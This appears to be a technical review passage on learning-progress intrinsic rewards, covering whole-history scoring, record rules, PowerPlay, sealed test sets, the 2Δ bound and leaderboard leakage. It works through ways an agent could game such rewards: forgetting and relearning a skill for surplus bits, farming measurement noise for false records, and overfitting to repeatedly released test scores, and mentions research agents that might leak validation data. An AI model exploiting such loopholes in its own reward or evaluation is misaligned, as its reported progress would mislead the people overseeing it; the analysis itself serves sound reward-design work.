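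Adding and subtracting c(t, t), the cost of each observation just after the model trained on it, splits the total in two:

total reward = Σ [c(t, t−1) − c(t, t)] − Σ [c(t, T) − c(t, t)]

The first part of the whole-history score is the one-step improvement reward, which Bhaskara and Wang criticised for ignoring everything except the current transition. The second part adds whatever the model has since gained on each observation and subtracts whatever it has since lost, so it penalises forgetting, which the one-step reward does not.

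The penalty for forgetting depends on how much data the agent has stored. If code length rises by 4 bits on each of 10 observations, the score falls by 40 bits, but a drop of 0.1 bits on each of 1,000 others raises it by 100. The agent can therefore lose a rare skill and still have a positive score. He and Lin's measure of cumulative forgetting would reveal the loss, because it averages the rises in code length over the history without subtracting improvements elsewhere.

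### The 40-bit surplus

The identity also shows that whole-history scoring leaves a loophole. The following example is new.

Suppose the agent's history contains 100 instances of a pattern. Each needs 1 bit when the model knows the pattern and 5 bits when it has forgotten it. The model forgets, ten new instances arrive, and then the model relearns the pattern:

| Event | Bits for the pattern before | Bits after | Reward |
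|---|---|---|---|
| Model forgets | 100 | 500 | −400 |
| Ten instances arrive | 500 | 550 | 0 |
| Model relearns | 550 | 110 | +440 |

The agent gains 40 bits but knows no more than it did at the start. If it had kept the skill, it would have encoded the ten new instances at 1 bit each from the beginning and earned nothing. In general, the gain is the number of new instances times the extra bits each one needs while the pattern is forgotten. The gain does not depend on how many instances the agent had stored, and the agent can earn it again with the next ten.

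The ten instances must all arrive before the model learns from any of them. If the model instead trains on each one as it arrives and improves by 1 bit each time, the instances take 5, 4, 3, 2 and then 1 bit to encode. The surplus is then 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 bits, however many more instances follow. A slow learner can therefore earn more from this cycle than a fast one.

The same is true of patterns the agent has never seen. If it learns a new pattern from the first example, it earns 4 bits. If it collects ten examples before learning from any of them, it earns 40. So the reward depends partly on the path the agent took, not only on what its model has learned by the end. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, examine a related problem in rewards for changes of belief, where how evidence arrives can matter more than how much arrives.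 They judge a policy by how well the history it collects could substitute for the experience of other policies. By that standard, an agent that keeps its records loses no evidence when its model forgets and gains none by relearning, so a cycle of forgetting and relearning is valuable only for the new instances the agent collects during it.

Discounting makes the cycle less attractive, because the agent pays for forgetting first and earns the larger sum later. Suppose one new instance arrives per step and the model relearns after ten steps:

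| Stored instances | γ | Discounted gain from one cycle (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | +32 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −2 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | −346 |
| 100 | 0.999 | +36 |

These numbers reflect a threshold at roughly N = 1/(1−γ), above which the cycle stops being worthwhile. For each step that the model stays ignorant, the agent gains the extra bits on one new instance. But it also recovers the extra bits on all N stored instances one step later, which reduces their discounted value by a fraction 1−γ. A discounting agent therefore has a reason to forget something only if it has seen it few times relative to its horizon.

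This incentive exists in theory, but to find it by trial and error, an agent would have to accept a penalty of 400 bits for a net gain of 40. It would also need a way to make a model that trains on its whole history forget part of that history.

### Averaging over the history and rejecting worse models

Dividing the score by the length of the history makes the reward progress per stored observation. This removes the surplus if the history contains only the pattern, because the agent loses 400/100 = 4 by forgetting and regains 440/110 = 4 by relearning. If the history also contains 900 other observations, the agent loses 400/1,000 = 0.400 and regains 440/1,010 = 0.436. The net gain of 0.036 is 4 bits times the rise in the pattern's share of the history, from 10% to 10.9%.

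Averaging does limit how fast such gains can build up. If no observation takes more than 5 bits to encode, a new observation can raise the average code length of t observations by at most 5/t bits. The total reward over T steps is then at most 5·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), or about 72 bits per observation after a million steps.

The same division also shrinks the reward for real discoveries. In this example, learning an entirely new pattern from ten instances would earn 40/1,010 = 0.040, so the cycle of forgetting and relearning still earns 90% as much as learning something new. Averaging makes both rewards smaller as the history grows, but it hardly changes the choice between them unless the forgotten pattern makes up much of that history.

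Rejecting worse compressors has a more direct effect. If the system adopts a new compressor only when it needs fewer bits for the stored history, the 400-bit loss in the example cannot happen on its own, and the agent has nothing to relearn. The rule still permits forgetting when a larger gain elsewhere outweighs the loss. Suppose the history contains 100 instances each of patterns A and B, and the model can hold only one pattern, at present A. The agent collects ten more instances of B. Switching to B now saves 440 bits on B and adds 400 on A, so the system accepts the switch and the agent earns 40. After 20 more instances of A, switching back earns another 40. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, although its model never holds more than one pattern at a time. Preventing this requires a rule that protects each skill separately.

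### Why practice moved to shorter histories

Schmidhuber thought it was feasible to store an agent's whole history. He estimated that half the storage capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, comparable to a film of reasonable resolution, and he expected affordable machines to exceed that capacity soon.

Testing models on the agent's whole history takes a lot of computation. If the agent makes one observation per step and the system tests each new model on everything so far, a run of a million steps takes about 500 billion predictions, or twice that if the system also retests the old model each time instead of saving its result from the previous step. Testing less often reduces the work but delays the reward. A computer that can check 100 stored observations per step needs 10,000 steps to test one model on a million observations, and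 100,000 steps once the history reaches ten million. Schmidhuber warned that such delays could place a heavy burden on the learning algorithm.

His list of future work in 2008 included finding out when progress could be measured accurately without frequent, computationally demanding tests on the entire history. *On Learning to Think* (2015) concedes that such tests seem impractical at first glance, but suggests that it may be possible to track which parts of a model encode which parts of the history. If a training step changed only a few parts, the system would need to retest only the observations that depend on them. This suits a model made of separate modules better than an ordinary network, where most weights affect most predictions and few observations could be skipped.

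Others, including Kim and colleagues, score progress only on the current sample instead of the whole history. This takes little computation, but it removes the penalty for forgetting anything outside the sample.

### Random samples of stored experience

A less drastic way to save computation is to test both models on the same random sample of the history. If every stored observation is equally likely to enter the sample, the average progress on the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average progress on the whole history, so the expected penalty for forgetting is the same as it would be with the whole history.

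Individual penalties for forgetting rare skills are very noisy. Suppose a pattern accounts for 100 of the million observations in the agent's history, and each sample contains 1,000 observations. About 90% of samples contain no instance of the pattern, so the agent usually receives no penalty when the model forgets it. When an instance appears, its loss is multiplied by about 1,000 in an estimate of the total. The penalty is correct on average, but the agent may need a great many samples to learn that forgetting reduces its reward. The score must also be allowed to go negative, because clipping it at zero would reward the agent for this noise.

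A designer who cannot store the whole history has to decide what to discard. If a fixed-size buffer drops its oldest entries, the agent can wait until observations leave it, then forget and relearn them for reward. Reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed number m of observations, is safer. Once the sample is full, it adds the t-th observation with probability m/t, replacing a random entry. Every observation so far is then equally likely to be in the sample, and the agent cannot choose which ones are removed.

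The agent can still influence the proportions in the sample. If the sample contains ten instances of a pattern, the agent can gather other data until only five remain, let the model forget the pattern, losing 5 × 4 = 20 bits, then gather new instances until there are ten again and earn 40 bits by relearning. This is the share effect that averaging does not prevent. It becomes slower as the agent ages, because the agent has to double its history to halve a pattern's share.

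### Cross-validated progress

In *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012), the agent stores every outcome it has seen for each pair of a state and an action. For each pair, it fits one model to all the outcomes and another to all except the last k, with k = 10 in the experiments. Progress is the drop in prediction error from the second model to the first. To avoid testing a model on its own training data, the method uses leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each outcome with a model fitted to all the others.

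No outcome ever leaves the scoring set, and the agent cannot dilute one situation by collecting data in another. In these experiments it cannot forget either, because its models are tables of counts. If it leaves a situation for 10,000 steps, the counts for that situation stay the same, and it earns nothing extra for coming back. Getting the same protection with a neural network would take a lot of compute, because the designer would have to train the network twice from stored data for every score. If the designer instead compared saved versions of a continually trained network, forgetting could affect the score again.

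The experiments used a grid of 25 states with some very unpredictable transitions. They compared the progress-based versions with two standard methods, R-MAX and BEB, which judge how well the agent knows a situation by counting its visits. When the standard methods had the right settings for the grid, all the methods found the best route, but the progress-based versions took moderately more steps. With random settings, the standard methods no longer found it, while the progress-based versions, which did not need such settings, still did. In a third test, actions in one state along the best route began to have different effects after 900 steps. The standard methods could not recover, but the progress-based agents noticed the change and explored that state again.

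That last test raises a problem for any score based on old data, because a model that adapts to a changed world gets worse at predicting the past. Suppose an action has led to state X 100 times and then leads to state Y ten times. If the model starts with one imaginary count for each of the 25 states, then after updating on the Y outcomes it needs about 33 fewer bits to encode them and about 11 more to encode the X outcomes. Its progress on the full set is +0.20 bits per outcome, so the score still counts the adaptation as progress.

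However, Lopes and colleagues define progress as the cross-validated error before the last ten outcomes minus the error after them, and treat this as approximately the same quantity. In this example, their definition gives −0.41 because the second average includes the ten surprising outcomes and the first does not. As with two-window scoring, both the data and the model have changed between the two measurements.

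The full method adds a margin that grows with the spread of the prediction errors, and this margin could still direct the agent to the changed state. But as the paper defines it, the margin does not shrink with the number of visits. The errors on a randomly flashing light stay equally spread out however long the agent watches, so a large margin could draw the agent back to noise.

### Interestingness as expected future progress

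All of these scores measure learning after it has happened. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, object that a system that generates its own tasks must decide where to spend computation before it knows what it will learn. They define interestingness as expected future compression progress, which they say is hard to predict because the learner keeps changing, each measurement of true progress may require a full round of training, and it is hard to tell which examples in a large batch caused an improvement.

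Their later paper, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), examines when past progress predicts future progress. It considers the shortest program that reproduces both a new object and the compressed record of the agent's past within a given running time. As the time limit rises, the length of this program falls in sudden drops, each of which is a discovery. The paper shows that the time since the last drop matters most. Under two of the three assumptions it considers about which objects are likely, the chance of another drop falls exponentially with that time. The size of the last drop matters very little, whereas curricula such as the one for Minecraft rank tasks by the size of recent changes.

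The proofs concern running times far too long for any physical computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran about 2.5 billion short programs on three simple computing systems, each for at most 100,000 steps. Again, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. These experiments measured the compression of fixed strings by exhaustive search and involved no agent or neural network.

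The theory does not address forgetting, which cannot occur under its definitions. Any program that finishes within a short time limit also finishes within a longer one, so the shortest description can never get longer as the limit rises. A neural network's loss, however, can rise, and when it falls again, the recovery would look like a recent discovery. A system that ranked tasks by how recently they yielded progress would then return to the relearned task because it would predict more progress there. Counting only drops in loss below its previous lowest value would avoid this.

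Rewarding an agent for expected future progress could strengthen the incentive to forget. In the 40-bit example, a model that has just forgotten the pattern has 400 bits of easily predictable progress ahead of it. A predictor with access to the model's current state would raise its estimate immediately, so the agent would be rewarded for forgetting even before it relearned anything. Herrmann and Schmidhuber propose interestingness mainly as a way to choose what to learn from. In that role, a mistaken estimate would waste computation on old material but give the learner no reason to forget.

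## Paying only for new records or for skills that are kept

A designer can remove the reward for relearning without charging the agent for forgetting. The agent then earns reward only when its loss on a fixed scoring set falls below the lowest value so far. Write B(t) for that lowest value after step t, starting from B(0) = E(0). Under this record rule the reward is

r(t) = B(t−1) − B(t)

which is zero unless step t sets a new record. The rewards telescope, so the total after T steps is E(0) − B(T), the starting loss minus the best loss ever reached. An agent that forgets a skill and relearns it to its old level earns nothing, because B has not changed.

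Suppose the loss starts at 5, goes to 2, 5, 2 and 1, and finally returns to 5:

| Change in loss | Clipped progress | Signed progress | Record rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 2 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 to 5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 to 2 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total so far | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 to 5 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Final total | 7 | 0 | 4 |

Whenever the model's performance is its best so far, the record rule gives the same total reward as signed progress. After the last change, the model is as bad as it was at the start, but under the record rule the agent keeps its reward of 4.

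Wu, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Improvement Heuristics for Solving Routing Problems*, used this reward to train a network that shortens delivery routes one small change at a time. The network earns reward only when a route is shorter than the shortest one so far. A longer route earns zero instead of a penalty, so the network can pass through worse routes on the way to a better one. *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for the same reason, but starts a new record whenever a search restarts. If a learning-progress reward reset its record this way, the agent could once again earn reward for relearning what it had forgotten.

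In route planning, later setbacks do no harm because the program returns the best route it found. When a neural network forgets a skill, its best version is lost unless the designer saved a copy of the weights when the network set the record.

### After the record

Once the agent has set a record, it isn't penalized for forgetting, but it has to regain its old level before it can earn more reward. Suppose the next record is worth 1 bit and takes 100 steps to reach. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that reward is now worth 0.37 bits. If the agent first forgets something that takes 200 steps to relearn, the same reward is worth only 0.05 bits. An agent that plans ahead therefore has some reason to keep its skills until it has no more records to set.

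Unlike discounted signed progress, rewarding only new records does not discourage learning that makes the model worse before it helps. In the earlier example, loss rises by 1 bit, then falls by 3 bits 110 steps later. If the model starts at its lowest loss so far, the agent is not penalized for the rise and earns 2 bits for the new record, or 0.66 bits after discounting.

When an agent learns several skills, the designer must choose between keeping one record for their average loss and keeping a separate record for each. With separate records, an agent can collect the full reward for 100 skills even if its model never holds more than one at a time. It can't collect the reward for any skill twice, but the total reward no longer measures what the model can do at any given moment.

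### False records from noise

Noisy measurements can set records without any learning. Suppose the designer tests an unchanged model on a new random sample of the scoring set each time, so every reading has an independent error. The agent's total reward is the first reading minus the lowest. On average, the first reading equals the true loss and the lowest is below it, so the agent earns a reward for noise.

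For Gaussian errors, the average total after T readings is at most σ√(2 ln T). *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves this bound by showing that the expected largest of T errors is at most (ln T)/δ + σ²δ/2 for every positive δ, then choosing the δ that minimizes this expression. The paper also cites a lower bound that grows at the same rate when the readings are independent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of several independent readings is biased for any noise distribution.

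| Readings | Upper limit | Average with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15σ | 1.54σ |
| 1,000 | 3.72σ | 3.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26σ | 4.86σ |

Measurement noise lets an agent earn reward by having its model measured repeatedly, but each new record takes longer to reach. Clipped progress, which counts gains between single readings and ignores losses, would earn the agent about 560σ from noise over 1,000 comparisons, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one reading.

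False records also delay the reward for real learning. After 1,000 readings, the record is typically about 3.24σ below the true loss. If the true loss then falls by σ, only about one reading in 80 will beat the record.

Averaging several readings reduces σ. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) calculates the effect for a search that kept the best of 10 to about 30 candidates, each scored on 48 tasks. With one run per candidate, the upper limit on the bias was 0.05 to 0.06, and averaging four runs halved it. The search also measured the winner again after each accepted change, so a lucky score did not become the baseline for the next round. In a progress reward, the designer would have to use the second measurement to calculate the reward as well as the baseline. If the agent earned reward for the lucky reading and the record then moved back up, the next lucky reading would earn the same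 reward again.

Another remedy is to require a minimum improvement. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed this for machine learning competitions, where teams that submit many entries can begin to fit the noise in the test data. A new entry counts only if its loss is lower than the previous best by more than a margin η, and the organiser then rounds that loss to the nearest multiple of η. With losses between 0 and 1, a team can set only about 1/η records. For k entries and n test examples, Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) simplifies the method by displaying the best rounded score.

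A slow learner still earns its reward under a margin of η. The record changes only once the small gains add up to more than η, and the agent then earns reward for all of them, apart from rounding.

Mittal and Gupta tested the Ladder against a program that proposed changes to a model after seeing its scores on a reused test set. Apparent progress exceeded true progress by 3.24 with ordinary scoring and by 0.00 with the Ladder. Rounding alone had the same effect, so the test doesn't show that keeping a record was necessary.

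### The item rule in Minecraft

In the Minecraft study by Kanitscheider and colleagues, a form of the record rule stopped the agent from repeatedly earning the exploration bonus for the same items. Picking up another copy of an item earned a bonus only if the agent then held more copies than it had before in that episode. An agent that had held at most three logs would earn nothing by dropping two and picking them up again, and would get its next bonus for logs only when it held four.

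The program can count items exactly, so noise cannot create false records. But the agent loses nothing by dropping a log after earning the bonus, and if it uses three logs to make something, it earns nothing for replacing them. The record resets in each episode. The bonus is meant to encourage exploration within an episode, so this matters less than it would for a reward meant to measure lasting skill.

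### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a way to train a problem solver that rejects changes which cause forgetting. The solver may be a neural network or any other program. The system invents its own tasks and keeps a list of those the solver has learned. It accepts a change only if the new solver can do a task that the old one could not, and can still do everything on the list. The search works as follows:

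1. A search algorithm produces a candidate program and gives it a limited amount of time.
2. The candidate invents a task, including a test of whether the solver has succeeded, and changes a copy of the solver.
3. The candidate tries to show that the old solver fails the new task, while the changed copy passes it and every earlier task.
4. If it cannot show this in time, the system discards the changes and tries another candidate. When it has tried all the candidates allowed, it doubles the time limit.
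5. If the candidate succeeds, the system adds the task to the list, adopts the new solver and starts again.

A new task can also be an old one with a tighter limit on time or storage. Schmidhuber suggests requiring each reduction in time or storage to exceed a threshold, so that the system does not produce a long series of tiny improvements.

Checking every earlier task takes more time as the list grows. A system that learned 1,000 tasks would need about 500,000 tests even if it never had to reject a candidate. To run fewer tests, the system records which tasks use each part of the solver, such as each weight of a network. It then retests only the tasks that use a part it has changed. It could also freeze all the parts in use and only add new ones. The search favours changes that it can check quickly, so it tends to find changes that affect few earlier tasks.

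If the environment is noisy or changes over time, an old task may not be repeatable. In that case, the system feeds the solver the recorded observations and checks that it still produces the recorded actions. This preserves the old behaviour, which may no longer work in the changed environment. Schmidhuber also describes a looser version that accepts a change if the probability of forgetting anything is below a threshold. The risk accumulates over many changes, so if 100 accepted changes each had an independent 1% chance of causing forgetting, the chance of at least one loss would be 63%.

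*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tested the idea on two small problems. In the first, a network assigned one of two labels to points in a square. Each new task was to give a point the opposite of its current label while keeping all the labels already learned. About half the search time went to simplifying the network. The boundary between the labels was straight at first and became more curved as the list of learned tasks grew.

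In the second experiment, a network with 1,120 connections moved a small viewing window over a photograph of Lugano. Each task gave the network a set of input numbers, and the network had to move the window, stop and end in a particular internal state. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system completed 340 tasks, of which 67 were new skills and the rest were simplifications of the network. The search tried changing one to 15 weights at a time, but the changes that produced new skills altered only 2.9 on average. This supports the prediction that the search would favour changes that disturb few old tasks.

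The system rejected any new skill that would have caused forgetting, so the absence of forgetting is not an independent finding. The published figures for the second experiment come from one run, although Srivastava and colleagues report consistent results in many others. They gave the system no external tasks, so the experiments do not show whether its self-made skills were useful for anything else.

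### Can trivial tasks fill the list?

Under PowerPlay's strict rule, a system can't make a forgotten task count as new, but it can keep adding trivial tasks. The labelling tasks in the first experiment were close to trivial, because each label was the opposite of the one the network had given before and no outside fact made it correct.

Schmidhuber considers a solver that uses an unused part of itself for each trivial task, which makes checking the old tasks very easy. He expects this to end by the time storage runs out, if not sooner, because reusing existing parts will often be the quicker way to solve something new. Simple tasks also stop qualifying once the solver has learned a general method for them. But he acknowledges that a supply of easy tasks may keep the system from learning hard ones, at least for a time.

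A storage limit does not solve the problem if the tasks are arbitrary. A list of random labels has no pattern, so a solver cannot compress it. Since the strict rule forbids forgetting any of the labels, they could permanently take up space that the solver needs for useful skills. The designer can reduce this risk by restricting which tasks the system may invent or by regularly adding tasks from outside, which Schmidhuber suggests as a way to push the system in a useful direction.

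### Charging for forgetting, ignoring it or forbidding it

Suppose a model is at its record, and the designer scores its total loss over a fixed set of skills. The three approaches treat the same changes differently:

| Change | Signed progress | Record rule | PowerPlay's strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains a skill worth 3 bits and loses one worth 1 bit | +2 | +2 | Rejected |
| Forgets a skill worth 1 bit | −1 | 0 | Rejected |
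| Relearns that skill | +1 | 0 | Does not arise |

The record rule works well when the designer saves the best model and has no use for later ones. If the agent must keep using its current model, signed progress is better because it gives the agent a reason to preserve its skills. PowerPlay's rule works no matter how heavily an agent discounts later penalties, because a rejected change never takes effect.

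Forbidding all forgetting can also stop useful learning. A solver with little spare capacity cannot give up a minor skill for an important one, or drop a method that no longer works. Schmidhuber offers a softer version that accepts a change if it lowers the total cost of all tasks on the list by more than a threshold, so the solver may forget some tasks if it gains enough on others. As long as the list stays the same, each accepted change lowers the total cost, so the solver cannot return to an earlier state. Adding more tasks of one kind could still make it switch back, as with patterns A and B under whole-history scoring.

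Even the strict version protects only the tasks on its list. If the system invents all the tasks itself, it can remain able to solve every one of them and still lose a skill that the designer cares about but never added a task for.

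## Scoring progress on a fixed hidden test set

A designer can choose the scoring set before training starts and keep it hidden from the agent, instead of relying on tasks the system invents for itself. Mittal and Gupta propose rewarding signed progress on such a set. As with signed progress on any fixed set, the rewards telescope to E(0) − E(T), where E here is the model's average loss on the hidden test set.

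The proposal has four conditions:

1. The test set stays the same throughout the run, and nothing the agent does affects which examples it contains.
2. The reward includes negative progress.
3. The loss has a lower limit, so the total reward has an upper one.
4. The agent cannot inspect or alter the examples, and the model never trains on them. The agent learns about the set only through the scores that the designer releases.

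Keeping the examples hidden takes some engineering when the agent can write and run code. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied AI research agents that trained models and had them scored on validation data. In their main experiments, the examples were kept outside the agents' workspace, and an agent could only submit a model to a separate program and receive a score. They warn that validation data can still leak, because the language model behind an agent may have seen it during training, or the agent could load a ready-trained model that had learned from some of it. To prevent the second kind of leak, they made the agents train their models from scratch on tasks such as ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs.

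### The 2Δ theorem

A designer may want a model that solves every puzzle of a certain kind, but can test it on only a sample of n puzzles. The true loss, E, is the average loss over all such puzzles, and the measured loss, Ê, is the average over the n puzzles in the test set. The agent's reward depends on Ê.

Suppose that Ê is within Δ of E for every model the agent could reach. The rewards telescope, so

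total reward = Ê(0) − Ê(T)

The first measurement can be too high by at most Δ, and the last can be too low by at most Δ:

Ê(0) ≤ E(0) + Δ

Ê(T) ≥ E(T) − Δ

Substituting both into the total gives

total reward ≤ E(0) − E(T) + 2Δ

The agent's reward therefore exceeds its true improvement by at most 2Δ. For example, if the true loss is 3.0 at both ends of the run and Δ is 0.1, the measured loss might be 3.1 at the start and 2.9 at the end. The agent then earns 0.2 for no improvement. It cannot increase this excess by going through the same states again, because the measured losses of all the models between the first and the last cancel, including their errors.

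The next step is to find out how large Δ is. Mittal and Gupta use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its expected value. It requires a loss with a limited range, so they treat any probability below 0.01 as 0.01, which caps the loss at R = −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. (One side effect is that forgetting costs the agent nothing more once the probability of the right answer has fallen below 1%.) For a single model chosen without reference to the test set, the chance that the measured loss is off by more than Δ is at most

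2·exp(−2nΔ²/R²)

For N such models, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than Δ is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for Δ gives

2Δ = 2R·√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With R = 4.6 and δ = 0.05:

| Reachable models (N) | 2Δ with 512 test examples | 2Δ with 16,384 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
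| 1,000,000 | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| 2^1,472 | 9.20 | 1.63 |

Multiplying the number of models, N, by a thousand raises the limit only slightly, because N appears inside a logarithm. To halve the limit, the designer needs four times as many test examples.

### Why the bound can be useless for neural networks

The 2^1,472 in the last row of the table is the number of possible settings of only 46 weights of 32 bits each. With 512 test examples, the formula gives a limit of 9.2. This guarantees nothing, because the measured loss can fall by at most 4.6 and the true loss can rise by at most 4.6, so the excess can't exceed 9.2 anyway. For a network with a million such weights, the designer would need about 940 million test examples to bring the limit down to 1.

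The theorem still holds for such networks, but it becomes vacuous because Δ may be very large. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge this and suggest replacing N with a measure of how many meaningfully different models the network can represent, but do not calculate one for the networks they trained.

A designer can also limit the count of reachable models by counting possible reward histories. If the model never trains on the test set, the set can influence it only through the rewards. With the starting point and random numbers fixed, the same rewards always produce the same final model, so there are at most as many final models as reward histories. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) make this description-length argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If an analyst receives k bits of feedback, at most 2ᵏ different analyses can follow.

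In a new example, suppose each reward carries 10 bits and the test set has 16,384 examples. After 5,000 rewards there are 2^50,000 possible histories, and the formula gives 9.5, so there is again no guarantee. If the designer releases only 50 rewards, there are 2^500 possible histories and the formula gives 0.95.

The length of the run therefore still matters, although it does not appear in the 2Δ theorem. A longer run usually releases more feedback, which makes more models reachable and increases Δ. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the penalty for adapting to the scores enters through Δ.

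The experimenters also measured Δ directly for finite families of models. It shrank in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the theoretical n^−0.5, and the formula overestimated its size. This confirms the statistics for models sampled in advance, but it is little evidence about a network that has spent thousands of steps adapting to its score.

### The comparison with other rewards

The main experiment used ARC-TGI, a collection of programs that generate grid puzzles in which the solver must turn one grid into another. Mittal and Gupta used 24 families of puzzles with learnable rules and added 8 families of pure noise. They trained a model for 5,000 steps, with 20 random seeds for each reward, and the test set normally had 512 examples per family. A scheduler chose what to train on:

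1. It picks one of the 32 families. It usually favours families with high weights, but it spreads a small share of its choices evenly.
2. The model trains on new puzzles from that family.
3. The system measures the change in loss on the sealed test set.
4. The scheduler raises the family's weight if the loss fell and lowers it if the loss rose. The adjustment is larger for families that it rarely picks, to make up for how seldom it tries them.

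The comparison kept the scheduler the same and changed only the reward. The alternatives to the progress reward included prediction error and random network distillation (RND), which rewards novelty, measured by how badly a predictor copies a fixed random network. In a small demonstration with images of digits, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) found that the predictor's error on new images of a class fell as it trained on more examples of that class. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that for idealized, infinitely wide networks, the expected squared error equals the disagreement within a large group of separately trained networks. RND therefore measures how unfamiliar an input is, unlike a progress reward, which measures whether the model is improving.

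The third rival was the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017). One network is trained to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. This training encourages features that represent what the agent can affect and leave out things like leaves moving in the wind. A second network predicts those features of the next observation, and its error is the reward. Pathak and colleagues had considered rewarding learning progress to deal with noise, but wrote that there were "no known computationally feasible mechanisms" for measuring it.

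The results also cover a scheduler that chose evenly among the families and one that knew which were learnable. Accuracy here is the share of a puzzle's active cells that the model filled in correctly.

| Reward or rule | Final accuracy | Training spent on random puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Only learnable families | 0.391 | 0% |
| Progress on the sealed test set | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Even choice | 0.376 | 25.0% |
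| RND | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| ICM | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

The progress reward beat prediction error by 0.0498 and ICM by 0.0407, and it outperformed both in all 20 seeds. It beat RND by 0.0159 and outperformed it in 17 of the 20 seeds.

Mittal and Gupta caution that the lead in accuracy is narrow, and they consider the smaller share of training spent on noise the more reliable result. But ICM spent even less on noise and still learned less, so avoiding noise was not enough. ICM probably also favoured the wrong learnable puzzles. The progress reward reduced the share of noise by only about three percentage points compared with choosing evenly, and it had a large advantage on this measure only over prediction error.

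There was also little room for improvement. The scheduler that never chose a random puzzle was only 0.015 more accurate than choosing evenly among the puzzles, and the progress reward gained about 0.011 of that 0.015. On log-loss, which the progress reward measures directly, it scored 1.748 and RND scored 1.751, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

The progress reward had an advantage over the other rewards because its scores came from the kinds of puzzle the experimenters used to judge the final model. A designer who has such data would be right to use them, but the comparison reflects the value of that information as well as the value of measuring progress.

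The sealed test set also limits what the scheduler can gain from the random families. Mittal and Gupta prove that total progress on a random part of the set cannot exceed the starting log-loss minus the entropy of the answers. If each cell's colour is drawn uniformly from ten, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3, per cell. A model that starts by giving each colour equal probability can't earn anything. One that starts out confidently wrong, with a loss of 4 per cell, can earn at most 1.7 in total, by learning that the colours are unpredictable.

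The experiment did not test whether an agent would learn to forget in order to earn reward. The scheduler could only choose among puzzle families, and none of the compared rewards used clipped progress. The work is a preprint, uses synthetic puzzles, and has no known independent replication.

### Leakage through repeated use

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's loss if the model doesn't depend on the examples in it. A reward based on the test set creates such a dependence, because the agent does more of whatever raised its score. Some increases in the score come from peculiarities of the test examples and don't carry over to other data.

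Dwork and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation by the statistician David Freedman, in which no variable had any relation to the outcome. Freedman first selected the variables that by chance seemed related to it, then fitted a model to them using the same data. The usual tests gave false significant results. Statisticians can correct for the number of models tried if the list is fixed in advance, but the correction fails when each new model depends on the scores of the earlier ones.

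Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called Thresholdout, which reveals very little about the test set in most checks. It compares a result on the training data with the same result on the test data. The analyst learns only whether the two are close, unless they differ, in which case the analyst also receives a number with random noise added. The number of checks Thresholdout can support grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often.

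The Ladder also limits feedback, by releasing a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a margin η. Blum and Hardt prove its guarantee with a tree in which each node is a possible entry and each branch is a score it might receive. Because the Ladder's score rarely changes, its tree has fewer branches than an ordinary leaderboard's, and about (1/η + 2)·log₂(4t/η) bits are enough to identify any node after t entries. For η = 0.1 and 1,000 entries, that is about 183 bits. An ordinary leaderboard that returned 10 bits per entry could release up to 10,000 bits over the same number of entries.

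The search program that Mittal and Gupta used to test the Ladder saw only its scores on a test set of 200 examples. They ran it on a simplified task with a single grid cell, and compared apparent progress on the reused set with progress on fresh examples:

| How the designer released scores | Apparent minus true progress | Runs over the threshold of 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score on the same examples | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
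| Score on a fresh random subset | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One-shot release | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The threshold matches the 2Δ formula with N = 8,000, the number of scores the search received. This N would be right for 8,000 models chosen in advance. The search chose its models based on earlier scores, so it could have reached many more than 8,000, and the excess of 3.24 does not contradict the theorem. A result below the threshold does not mean the reward is accurate either, since the fresh subsets still left 1.37 of false progress.

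With exact scores, false progress exceeded the threshold in all 20 runs when the test set had 800 examples or fewer, and in none when it had 3,200 or more. It also stayed below the threshold in a separate version at the scale of the main experiment. The weakness therefore appeared when the agent received many exact scores from a small test set.

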